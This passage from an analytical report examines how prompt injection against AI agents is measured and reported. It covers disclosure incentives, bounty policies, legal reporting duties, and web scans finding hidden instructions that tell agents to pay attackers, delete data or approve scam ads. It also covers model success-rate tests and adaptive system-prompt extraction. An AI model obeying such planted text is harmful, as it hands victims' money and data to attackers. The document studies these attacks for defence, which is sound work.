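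The developer of the underlying model may never hear of the theft. If it does, it can argue that the vendor gave the assistant too much access, and the vendor can argue that the model should have ignored the hidden text. Developers publish threat reports about attackers they have caught, which also advertises their monitoring, but they have less reason to describe attackers they missed.

An outside researcher who finds the same weakness has almost the opposite incentives. Reporting a flaw in a famous product brings credit, invitations to speak and sometimes money, and the researcher has no customers to lose. The manager who uses the assistant gains little from publicity. She would probably complain to the vendor's support desk, but she might tell nobody if she had connected the assistant to her mail without permission.

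### Records that plaintiffs can demand

Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, expecting companies and governments to build and share collections of their own. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, concedes that this has not happened in the way he hoped. His explanation for companies' reluctance runs as follows:

1. To catalogue an incident is to document a harm.
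2. Anyone who sues for damages has to establish a harm.
3. During a lawsuit, the other side can demand a company's relevant documents, a process called discovery.
4. A frank internal account of what went wrong, and why, is exactly what the other side would want.
5. The companies that best understand their failures therefore have a reason not to write them down.

McGregor's main example is a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction. Roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending at the time. He thinks courts are increasingly willing to treat software as a product that can be defective.

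Prompt injection differs from that case because a criminal causes the loss by exploiting the product, so the company could blame the criminal. Years of public demonstrations weaken this defence, since it is hard to call a well-known attack unforeseeable. An internal memo warning that the assistant follows hidden instructions would weaken it further.

The argument also has limits. Lawyers can demand the assistant's logs and the staff's emails even if nobody has written an incident report, so a company that avoids writing one hides its analysis but not the underlying evidence. Concealing an incident also creates legal risk if the company had a duty to notify people. McGregor doesn't say how many companies have stopped keeping records, or cite a case that a plaintiff won using such a record. He is describing incentives, based on long experience of asking for such data, and he has an interest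 in getting more of it.

He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make assistants safer, but it would not add to the public record, and could make that record less complete if only the lawyers saw the full account.

He advises governments to begin with security incidents. Governments already coordinate the sharing of software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this helps both companies and the public. Collecting evidence of harm would increase the liabilities of powerful companies, which is much harder politically. He also wants governments to label collections of security incidents explicitly as AI security data, so that nobody mistakes them for a record of all AI harms.

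Prompt injection suits this approach because the company that runs the hijacked agent can report as a victim. But security reports may leave out what customers lost, and McGregor hopes governments will later broaden what they collect.

Aviation handles the fear of blame differently. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU rules that combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove names from reports, and avoid punishing the people who report. They conclude that reporting can be mandatory and still protect the reporter. Similar protection for reports of prompt injection would help a manager who fears for her job more than a firm that fears a lawsuit.

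### Reasons to disclose anyway

A firm that warns its customers early may stop some of them from paying false invoices, which also reduces what they can claim from it. A vendor with business customers often has less choice about whether to warn them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data on another company's behalf must tell that company about a breach without undue delay. A vendor that has told several hundred customers can't count on all of them to keep the breach secret.

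Somebody else may also publish first, as Khan did when Cline didn't answer his private warning. A company that expects a researcher, a customer or an extortionist to go public would usually prefer to give its own account.

Most of these pressures grow with the number of people affected. Many people might talk about a flaw that exposes 500 companies, but only a few could talk about a theft from one building firm, which may leave no trace outside the firm and its vendor.

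### Where a researcher can send an injection

Many software companies invite outsiders to report flaws. Some pay for valid reports through bug bounty programmes, while others publish rules for reporting but offer no money. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from lists by the research firm Gartner. It found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). About 40% ran bounties, and only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

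The team then counted which kinds of AI flaw the policies accepted or excluded. These are some of the results:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The 14 mentions of prompt injection come from at most 14 of the 264 companies, or about 5%. Prompt injection is accepted in 10 of those mentions, but a researcher who finds one in any other company's product has to guess whether it qualifies.

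How the researcher describes the flaw may matter as much as the flaw itself. No policy excluded unauthorised access to data, which includes an injection that makes an assistant leak files, so a sensible researcher would lead with the leak. The vendor might then file the report under data access, and a later search of its records for injections could miss it.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected of a model, and five excluded problems that a tester couldn't reproduce reliably. OpenAI argued that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, which is a reasonable argument but doesn't apply to indirect injection.

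Eight companies, including OpenAI, Dropbox and GitHub, excluded AI problems from their bounty programmes but offered an unpaid way to report them, such as a web form or an email address. A researcher who has spent a week on an injection could instead present it at a conference and get the credit, so the exclusions probably push some findings out of official channels and into blogs and talks. Piao and colleagues studied policies and did not follow researchers, so they can't say how many findings end up there.

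A company's policy can also differ from its practice. Cursor's policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities, yet the company had patched an injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Where AI flaws do qualify for rewards, pay is not the main obstacle to reporting. Of the 33 programmes that published what they pay for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

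Better bounties would not necessarily produce a fuller public record. Many programmes ask researchers to keep quiet until the vendor has fixed the flaw, and ten of the companies ran private, invitation-only programmes. Even if the products stayed the same, the number of public demonstrations could rise because companies turned researchers away, or fall because companies paid them and asked them to wait. These rules also change quickly. The team found 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025, more than half of which affected what researchers could test or report.

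Bounties create a larger bias. They pay researchers for proof that an attack works, which researchers normally get by attacking their own accounts. Nobody pays victims, such as the building firm that lost its invoices, for proof of harm. This helps to explain why Wang and colleagues found many demonstrated injections and few harmful ones, but it isn't evidence that thefts go unreported.

### What companies tell investors

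The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how far these rules bring AI harms into company filings in *Whose Risks Count?*.

The team collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. A language model sorted the incidents and the passages about AI in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 each. In half of these cases, the company never mentioned the type of risk that had caused harm, either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents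 (1.7%) themselves.

Companies were more likely to have mentioned the relevant type of risk for security incidents than for most others. They failed to mention it in 30% to 42% of incidents in the group that includes attacks on AI systems, compared with almost all cases of disinformation. But a mention means only that the company had warned about that type of risk, often in one general sentence.

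A warning in a company's filings can match an incident without being a report of it, as the case of Meta's support bot shows. In January 2026 Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". It had also said that its AI projects "may introduce" new vulnerabilities, and in its next filing, on 30 April, it changed this to "have introduced". Allmendinger and colleagues count the Instagram takeovers as covered because this type of risk appears in filings before and after 17 April, when the breach began. But Meta did not discover the problem until 31 May, so the April change can't have been a response to it. Meta's own account also suggests that the takeovers were not an injection. If so, an analyst who matched the warning to the case would be counting an injection that didn't happen.

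The low figure of 1.7% doesn't measure concealment, because filings are for investors, and an incident that is serious for its victims may be trivial to a company worth a trillion dollars. The study also began with incidents that were already public, so it can't show how many stayed secret, but it does show that filings are unlikely to reveal many incidents that aren't already public. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the sample because they were private, and a small builder would be outside it too.

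US law can also encourage companies to be vague. Private investors cannot sue a company under the main anti-fraud rule just for staying silent, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A company is in more legal danger if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. The SEC has settled such charges with Facebook, the publisher Pearson and Altaba, formerly Yahoo. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer broad warnings that remain accurate whatever has happened.

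More warnings in filings also don't mean that companies have suffered more attacks. Companies began to mention a new type of AI risk in 972 cases, and only 6% of those cases followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Most began after ChatGPT appeared, when people were widely discussing the risks of AI.

### One theft under seven reporting duties

The law can require a company to report an incident it would rather keep quiet, but only if the incident meets the law's criteria. Suppose a regional supplier of building materials uses the same assistant as the building firm. An injection makes the assistant send a stranger the files of 4,000 customers, with their names, addresses and unpaid invoices. Fraudsters then collect $250,000 from some of those customers. Nobody is physically hurt, and the supplier finds the hidden text that carried the injection.

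| Duty | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does the public see it? | Does it cover this theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system to a national authority | Usually 15 days, less for deaths or critical infrastructure | No general duty to publish | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No general duty to publish | Doubtful |
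| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only anonymised yearly summaries | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer to the state | 72 hours | No duty to publish the reports | No |
| GDPR | The supplier to a data protection authority | 72 hours | Usually not, but customers hear if the risk to them is high | Yes, if the GDPR applies to the supplier |
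| US state breach laws | The supplier to the people affected and often to state officials | Varies by state | In some states, such as Maine | Only if the files hold certain sensitive data |
| SEC rule on cyber incidents | Listed company to the SEC | Four business days after it decides the incident is material | Yes | No |

Article 73 probably doesn't cover the theft, because an email assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, however much data it leaks. The same software would probably count as high-risk if it ranked job applicants, because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. A leak of the applicants' files might then count as a serious incident, since the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

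Pustozerova and colleagues say Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. But the requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging rules, have been postponed to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so it is debatable whether anyone has to report before those dates. If anyone does, the duty to report began before the duty to keep the logs that a good report would need.

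Article 55 applies to the company that developed the model. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A lawyer could argue that the leak of 4,000 people's details falls into the last group. The developer would have to learn of the theft and accept that its model helped cause it, but the supplier and the vendor have most of the evidence.

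A company that builds both the model and the product on top of it would be better placed. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that, under the amended Act, such companies report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

The two American AI laws cover much larger events. Mengesha and colleagues describe both as applying to a handful of frontier developers and to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The breaches covered are those of the developer's own model, such as theft of the files that make it work, not theft of a customer's invoices. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The theft from the supplier would have to be 4,000 times as costly to pass the damage threshold.

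General privacy law is much more likely to cover the theft. Under the GDPR, the supplier must notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk. That exception probably wouldn't apply here, because fraudsters have already used the data. The duty applies whether or not the breach involves a high-risk system or a frontier model. American breach laws are narrower, because most cover only particular kinds of data, such as social security numbers or bank details with an access code. Names, addresses and unpaid invoices often wouldn't qualify.

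The GDPR requires such a report to describe the breach, the number of people affected, the likely consequences and the firm's response. It doesn't have to say whether an AI agent followed hidden instructions. The supplier could accurately write that an unauthorised person had obtained customer files by email. An authority might therefore hold many injection cases that no one can find, and most of its files are not public anyway.

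Breach laws can still reveal a lot when a case is large and involves consumers. The public got a figure for the Instagram takeovers from the Maine record, and Meta's account of the cause from its letter to Nebraska. Without those filings, people would have had to rely on the hackers' claims and Meta's statements to the press.

### Eighty-four days

Most of these deadlines start only when a company learns of the event or decides that it is serious, which can take weeks. For example, on 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. OpenAI became aware of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. This was not a prompt injection, because nobody had planted instructions for the agents.

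If OpenAI learned of the access on 1 August, it took 44 days to notice and another 40 to tell the government. If it learned on 31 August, it took 74 days to notice and another 10 to tell the government. Either way, more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew, so a law requiring instant notification would not have removed that part.

The remaining 10 to 40 days are longer than the GDPR's 72-hour deadline and could be shorter or longer than California's 15-day deadline. These are only rough comparisons, because the rules cover different events. Companies also need time to investigate, and one that reports too early may get the facts wrong.

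One case can't establish a typical delay for injections. OpenAI has far more staff and better records than a builder, which should make it quicker. It could also identify the affected party, which was certain to care. A small firm that finds hidden text in an old email might take longer to understand it, or might delete the email and change its settings.

### Proposals for a federal channel

The US has no general federal scheme for reporting AI failures. One proposal, H.R. 9333, comes close to what McGregor recommends. Three members of the House introduced it on 18 June, and it went to the House Science Committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026). The committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a voluntary programme under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with common definitions and a national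 database of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws.

The bill was still a proposal in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the Science Committee approved eleven AI bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Representative Jay Obernolte, who leads the package, hoped to combine its parts into one bill for a vote in December. According to the office of his co-author, Lori Trahan, the package would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, so the state duties in the table may change.

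Some members of Congress want companies to have less choice about what they report. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* describes a letter of 15 September in which ten of them warned against relying on "self-selected public reporting". The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous events to the Department of Commerce within seven days. The bill's examples include stolen models, systems that resist shutdown and capabilities for attacking critical infrastructure, none of which resembles the theft of 4,000 customers' files from a building supplier.

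Under H.R. 9333, people could report that theft but would not have to. The people most likely to use a voluntary channel are those who already want to report, mainly security researchers and companies that have fixed a flaw. A new national database might therefore add many demonstrated injections to the record at first, but only a few thefts.

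## How often attackers try and succeed

Anyone who collects web pages can search them for injected text without relying on victims or vendors to notice a theft and make it public. But the search covers only the first stage of an attack. The text may never reach an AI agent or change what the agent does.

### Planted text on the public web

In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, mostly static pages from the English-speaking web. The search had three steps:

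1. Software picked out pages with phrases that are common in injections.
2. Google's Gemini model judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it looked out of place on the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

A count based on the first step alone would have been nearly useless, because most of the matching pages were papers, tutorials and security articles about injection.

The genuine injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep AI agents off a site. Google labelled two further groups malicious, one meant to steal data and the other to destroy it, for example by deleting a user's files. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) also lists search manipulation and blocking agents under malicious intent, so its readers could apply Google's growth figure to a larger group than Google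 did.

That figure is a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. At the same pace, the category would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish a count for either month, so the rise could mean 25 pages becoming 33 or 25,000 becoming 33,000. Google also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of each snapshot. If the archive had grown from 2 billion pages to 2.64 billion, the number of malicious pages could have risen by 32% without such pages becoming more common.

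Most of what Google found was crude. It saw few attempts at data theft, and the one example it gives is a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. This may be partly because the search started from well-known phrases, so it would miss attackers who avoided them. The archive also leaves out most social media, and searching it couldn't find prompt injections sent by email.

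Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 on injections it had found on websites through its monitoring. It described 12 cases in detail and gave percentages for the whole collection, but it didn't say how many pages it had scanned or how many injections it had found. The largest group, 28.6%, was meant only to make a model produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data.

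Unit 42 grades the severity of injections by what the attacker seems to want, because it has little information about which ones work. It rates a hidden instruction for AI systems to delete their databases as "critical", even if every AI system that visits the page can only summarise it.

The most elaborate case was a scam page selling "military glasses", which Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. A heading in the March report calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but the text below it says that Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker. A count of attempts also needs a stated unit, since this page could count as either one attempt or 24. About a quarter of the pages in Unit 42's collection held more than one injection.

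### A trap with a public wallet

Outsiders can occasionally check whether planted text earned an attacker any money. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website found by the security company Zscaler. The site supposedly offered a Python library and used search-engine tricks to rank high in results. Hidden text told AI agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee small to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

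Zscaler then built a test agent that could browse the web and make cryptocurrency payments, and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. Payments to the real wallet are public, and none matched the fee, although the wallet had received some money.

The attacker may have had other wallets or been paid after Zscaler looked. But if the site really earned nothing, the most likely reason is that few agents with both a susceptible model and money to spend visited it. The laboratory test supplied both conditions, so its result of four in 26 is weak evidence of how often the trap would work on agents that come across the site.

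### Tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell prompt injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools, advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month, that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages they generate. An assistant may process some of these before its owner opens anything, which would make them useful for attacking the building firm.

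Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that agents would read the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. An advertisement isn't evidence that anyone has bought a tool or that it works. A buyer who used the tool for payments of $1 to $5, like those on the Python site, would need 30 to 150 successes a month to cover the subscription.

Proofpoint also writes that it has not yet seen attackers use hidden text regularly or on a large scale. Because the company filters email, this is better evidence about inboxes than a search of public web pages, but it covers only messages that Proofpoint can recognise as injections.

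Discussion on criminal forums is growing faster than confirmed use. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 forums from February to August 2026 and found a 67% rise in mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. The figure combines all three subjects, so it doesn't show how much discussion of prompt injection grew, and criminals often discuss agents as tools for their own attacks. For example, one seller offers an agent that scans other people's systems for weaknesses and charges the cost to stolen AI accounts. All discussion of AI on these forums grew by 45% in that period, so the three subjects' share of it rose by only about 15%.

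### Old attacks on new models

A published demonstration shows that an attack worked on one version of a product. To find out whether such attacks still work, Wang and colleagues rebuilt 43 reported injections offline and ran five current models on them, usually three times each. In a control version, neutral text of the same length replaced the injected text. Ordinary code checked for harm, such as private data reaching an outside address.

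The table gives the share of sessions that ended in harm. For comparison, it includes rebuilt incidents in which the agent used a malicious tool or package and incidents with no attacker.

| Model | Injection | Malicious component | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
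| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

The controls for all three groups caused harm in at most 1% of sessions, so the injected text caused nearly all of the harm in the first column. Harm also varied greatly by model. If an attacker sent the same injections to users of all five models, most of the victims would be users of two of them.

Well-known attacks succeeded much less often. Twelve of the rebuilt injections were public exploits against products, including EchoLeak, and they caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. In about a third of the sessions for which the team had logs, the injected text didn't reach the model.

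The follow-up tests support two explanations for this low rate. One is that some of the failures came from an incomplete copy of the product. Some rebuilt incidents of various kinds lacked a detail of the original product that the public report had left out. In four of the injection exploits, for instance, the missing detail was that the product's interface could send data out without a click from the user. Once the team restored the missing details, 8 of the 11 affected incidents produced the reported harm with at least one model.

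Models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. The team reran eight of the public exploits in this second phase. Five worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, while between zero and four worked on each of the five current models. EchoLeak didn't work on any model. The team also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the injected request as an attack and refused it.

Developers may have trained their models on these famous attacks. When the team showed three models the opening of each rebuilt incident, the models named the incident correctly in only 12 of 108 cases, which suggests that they weren't simply recognising the stories. Training could still have taught them to resist the kind of wording that published attacks use.

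These results therefore measure how well old attacks work on new models. A criminal could write a new attack, but in most of these tests the attack stayed the same after it failed.

### Attackers who can try again

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in any of its 138 sessions with injected text. Yet Deep and colleagues got the same model to reveal all three secrets in its system prompt. Their automated attacker sent ten messages in each round, read the replies and rewrote its best attempts for the next round. It reached its best result against Claude in round 300, after roughly 3,000 messages. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, or about 100 messages.

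These models had only their built-in safeguards. In tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off but with added defences, the weakest model-based defence failed in round 39 and the strongest in round 277. In each case, the attacker got almost nothing for many rounds and then extracted the secrets in a single reply. None of these defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a test that stopped there, at 250 messages, would have made the stronger ones look dependable.

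A stranger who emails the building firm can't see the assistant's response, so they can't revise the message in this way. But they may be able to buy the same assistant, practise on it privately and send the firm only the message that worked, in which case a company watching for repeated failed attempts would see none.

An attacker who tries many times can have a good chance of succeeding at least once, even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Real attempts are rarely independent. A message that fails once will probably fail again if it is sent to the same model unchanged. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

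A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the design of the test:

| Test | Attacker's tries | Did the attack adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 43 reported injections | Usually 3 per model | No | Harm in 0% to 28% of sessions, depending on the model |
| Zscaler, one live scam site | Not stated | No | 4 of 26 models paid |
| Dziemian and colleagues, public competition | About 272,000 by 464 people | Yes | About 3% of attempts succeeded |
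| Deep and colleagues, models without added defences | 10 per round, up to 500 rounds | Yes | All three models leaked all their secrets |

The competition's 3% success rate doesn't mean that its attacks were weaker than the rebuilt ones, because most of its scenarios also required participants to hide the attack from the user, and its total includes the failed attempts before each success. Deep and colleagues tested only direct injection.

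Adaptation also weakened some defences that don't rely on the model. Wang and colleagues tested checks on what an agent's tools may do, such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions. Across the five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions with these checks, about 4%. When the team changed the form of the forbidden action so that the check might not recognise it, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions, or 28%. The comparison is only rough, because the two sets cover different mixtures of incidents and some of those incidents had no attacker. Software that tracked where data came from did better, with no harm in 141 ordinary sessions and harm in 3 of 62 adapted ones.

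### Fewer successes per attempt, more failures

A model that resists injection better doesn't guarantee fewer injection failures. Suppose the vendor of the building firm's assistant halves the success rate of the injections it reads, but the assistant becomes more popular and attackers send more emails. All the figures are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use the assistant | 20,000 | 50,000 |
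| Injections read per firm | 2 | 3 |
| Injections read in total | 40,000 | 150,000 |
| Share obeyed | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Injection failures | 200 | 375 |
| Failures per 1,000 firms | 10 | 7.5 |

The vendor's claim that the assistant is twice as resistant would be correct, but the risk to an average firm would have fallen by only a quarter, because each firm receives more injections. The total number of failures would have risen by almost 90%.

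If the success rate halves, the total number of successful attacks still rises when the number of injections the assistant reads more than doubles. In this example that number nearly quadruples, mostly because more firms use the assistant. This can happen without attackers becoming more skilled or determined, because a message that once reached an inbox without the assistant may now reach one with it.

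The total also gives every failure equal weight. If the assistant gained the ability to pay bills in the second year, 375 failures could cost far more than 200 had before, even if most of them did no harm.

### What would make injection pay

The argument that criminals prefer cheaper methods depends on what each method earns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief emails 10,000 firms. If the message is a false invoice and one firm in 1,000 pays $2,000, the thief collects $20,000. If the message is a prompt injection, perhaps 5% of the firms, or 500, have an assistant that reads it. If 1% of those assistants follow the injected instructions, and one in five of those can give the thief something worth $2,000, the thief gets $2,000 from a single firm, a tenth of what the false invoice earns.

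Phishing and injection would earn the same if half of the firms used assistants, or if each successful injection were worth $20,000. A criminal who put hidden text in the false invoice would earn both sums, unless the text made a spam filter more likely to block the message. The economic argument therefore explains why criminals haven't abandoned phishing for injection better than it explains why they don't use both.

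Google expects prompt injection to become more attractive to attackers. It says attackers used to find the technique exotic and difficult, and a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and criminals can use their own agents to prepare attacks with less effort.

If an agent can make payments without asking for approval, an attacker can use an injection to get money directly, without selling stolen data or deceiving a person. Unit 42 found text meant to make an agent send $5,000 to an attacker's account, and Help Net Security describes similar payment instructions found by the security company Forcepoint. There is much less evidence that such attempts succeed. The transfer involving the Grok-linked wallet is confirmed, but the Python site had apparently collected none of its fees.

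A coding agent often runs on a developer's computer, alongside the passwords and tokens that control software used by many other people. One successful attack can therefore reach thousands of victims, as nearly happened with the unauthorised release of Cline. Attackers' calculations have probably changed most for coding agents, because real attackers targeted them both in that release and in the case of the instruction file planted on a customer's computer.

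An assistant with access to mail and files can collect in a minute data that an intruder might need days to find. But the attacker still has to get the data out and then sell it or use it for fraud or extortion. The tools that Proofpoint describes target this kind of access, so some sellers expect a market. Google's search for attacks found little serious activity, but it covered web pages, not the emails and invitations that such tools produce.

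Companies can make all three less attractive by requiring a person to approve important actions. When Wang and colleagues added a simulated user who approved only what the task required, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with approval (7 of 27) than without it (94 of 234), while the other four models completed a larger share. These figures pool different tasks, and a simulated user never gets tired of being asked. An office manager who approves 40 requests a day may stop reading them, which would raise the thief's expected earnings again.

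By mid-2026 most criminals had not changed their methods. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that they mainly use AI to speed up routine work, such as writing phishing messages. Proofpoint speculates that they have little reason to switch while attacks on people remain effective. Proofpoint also sells protection against phishing, so this explanation suits its business, but it fits the crude injections that Google found. Bitsight measured a fall in forum discussion of phishing, but it was only 8.5% in half a year, and criminals may discuss phishing less without doing less of it.

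Criminals who do target agents have a more reliable method than hidden text. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Help Net Security describes a separate campaign in which attackers set up about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malware, more than 800 of them posing as add-ons for AI agents. In the rebuilt incidents, malicious components caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, compared with 0% to 28% for injections, which suggests why this method appeals to criminals. Some components did their damage as soon as the agent called them, regardless of how the model would have responded to a suspicious instruction.

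This is consistent with the economic argument, but it also limits the argument's implications for safety. As agents gain access to money and code, criminals may attack them more often while still using injection sparingly. The losses would then appear in the records mainly as malicious software, including some cases where the agent got its instructions from the software's description.

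## How to tell a rising incident rate from rising reporting

Criminals could attack AI agents more often without adding to the number of reported injections, and that number could rise while agents were becoming safer to use. A count of reports is the product of several factors that can change independently:

Reported incidents = exposure × attempts per unit of exposure × success per attempt × harm per success × visibility

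The table gives each factor an invented value for one year.

| Factor | What it means for prompt injection | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Agent sessions that read content from outsiders | 100 million | 100 million sessions |
| Attempts per unit of exposure | Injected texts that agents read, per session | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 attempts |
| Success per attempt | Share of those texts that agents obey | 1% | 1,000 injection failures |
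| Harm per success | Share of failures that hurt someone | 20% | 200 incidents |
| Visibility | Share of incidents that reach the public record | 10% | 20 reported incidents |

The rate of attempts depends mainly on attackers, and the share that succeed depends mainly on the model and its defences. The share of successful attempts that cause harm depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do. Multiplying these three gives the incident rate, which here is 200 incidents in 100 million sessions, or 2 per million. Visibility, the share of incidents that get recorded, depends on everyone between the victim and the database.

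The equation is true by definition, but only if all its figures describe the same sessions. Google searched web pages for attempts, while Wang and colleagues tested whether rebuilt attacks succeed on current models. Multiplying the two results would be meaningless, because the pages in a web archive are not the texts that agents read, and most of the rebuilt attacks were old. The equation also assumes that every report describes a real incident, so an analyst has to remove demonstrations before using it.

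The measured rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If an average session used to include one outside web page and now includes ten, attempts per session could grow tenfold while attempts per page stay the same. Either unit is valid, but an analyst who switches between them will find a trend that doesn't exist.

The incident rate can also rise because a riskier kind of agent accounts for a larger share of sessions. Suppose email assistants have 1 incident per million sessions and coding agents have 10. With 90 million email sessions and 10 million coding sessions, there are 190 incidents, or 1.9 per million. If each grows to 200 million sessions, there are 2,200 incidents, or 5.5 per million. The overall rate has nearly tripled, but separate rates for email assistants and coding agents would show that neither has become more dangerous.

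### Three ways for reports to triple

Suppose the number of reported incidents rises from 20 to 60 in the following year. The change in the incident rate follows from this relation:

Change in rate = change in reports ÷ (change in exposure × change in visibility)

| | Sessions | Visibility | Real incidents | Incidents per million sessions | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 10% | 200 | 2 | |
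| Year 2, exposure up fourfold | 400 million | 10% | 600 | 1.5 | 0.75 times |
| Year 2, exposure up 1.5 times | 150 million | 10% | 600 | 4 | 2 times |
| Year 2, exposure up fourfold and visibility doubled | 400 million | 20% | 300 | 0.75 | 0.375 times |

The same 60 reports could therefore result from an incident rate that doubled or from one that fell by more than 60%. An analyst can work this out without knowing how many attempts there were or how often they succeeded.

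The analyst also doesn't need to know how high visibility is, as long as it stays the same. In the two rows where visibility doesn't change, using 1% instead of 10% for both years would make every estimate of real incidents ten times as large but leave the last column the same. But visibility probably does change, and estimates of the change are little better than guesses.

In the last row, real incidents still rose from 200 to 300. Police who investigate these cases would have 50% more of them, while a firm deciding whether to use an assistant would face a much lower risk per session. Injection would be "rising" only in the sense that there were more victims.

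### Yearly totals in the AI Incident Database

The best-known series, from the AI Incident Database (AIID), counts AI incidents of every kind. Its reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). In the first ten months of 2025, the count passed the total for 2024. At that pace, 2025 would end at least 20% higher than 2024.

Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, which falls under visibility in the equation. He did not say how much of the rise it explains.

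Reports of malicious actors using AI rose eightfold from 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. If journalists had simply become more interested in AI, we would expect reports of every kind of harm to rise. The breakdown is therefore evidence that something other than general press interest affected the counts, but it is weak evidence. Journalists may have moved from one subject to another, and a language model sorted the reports using a method that its developers had not fully validated.

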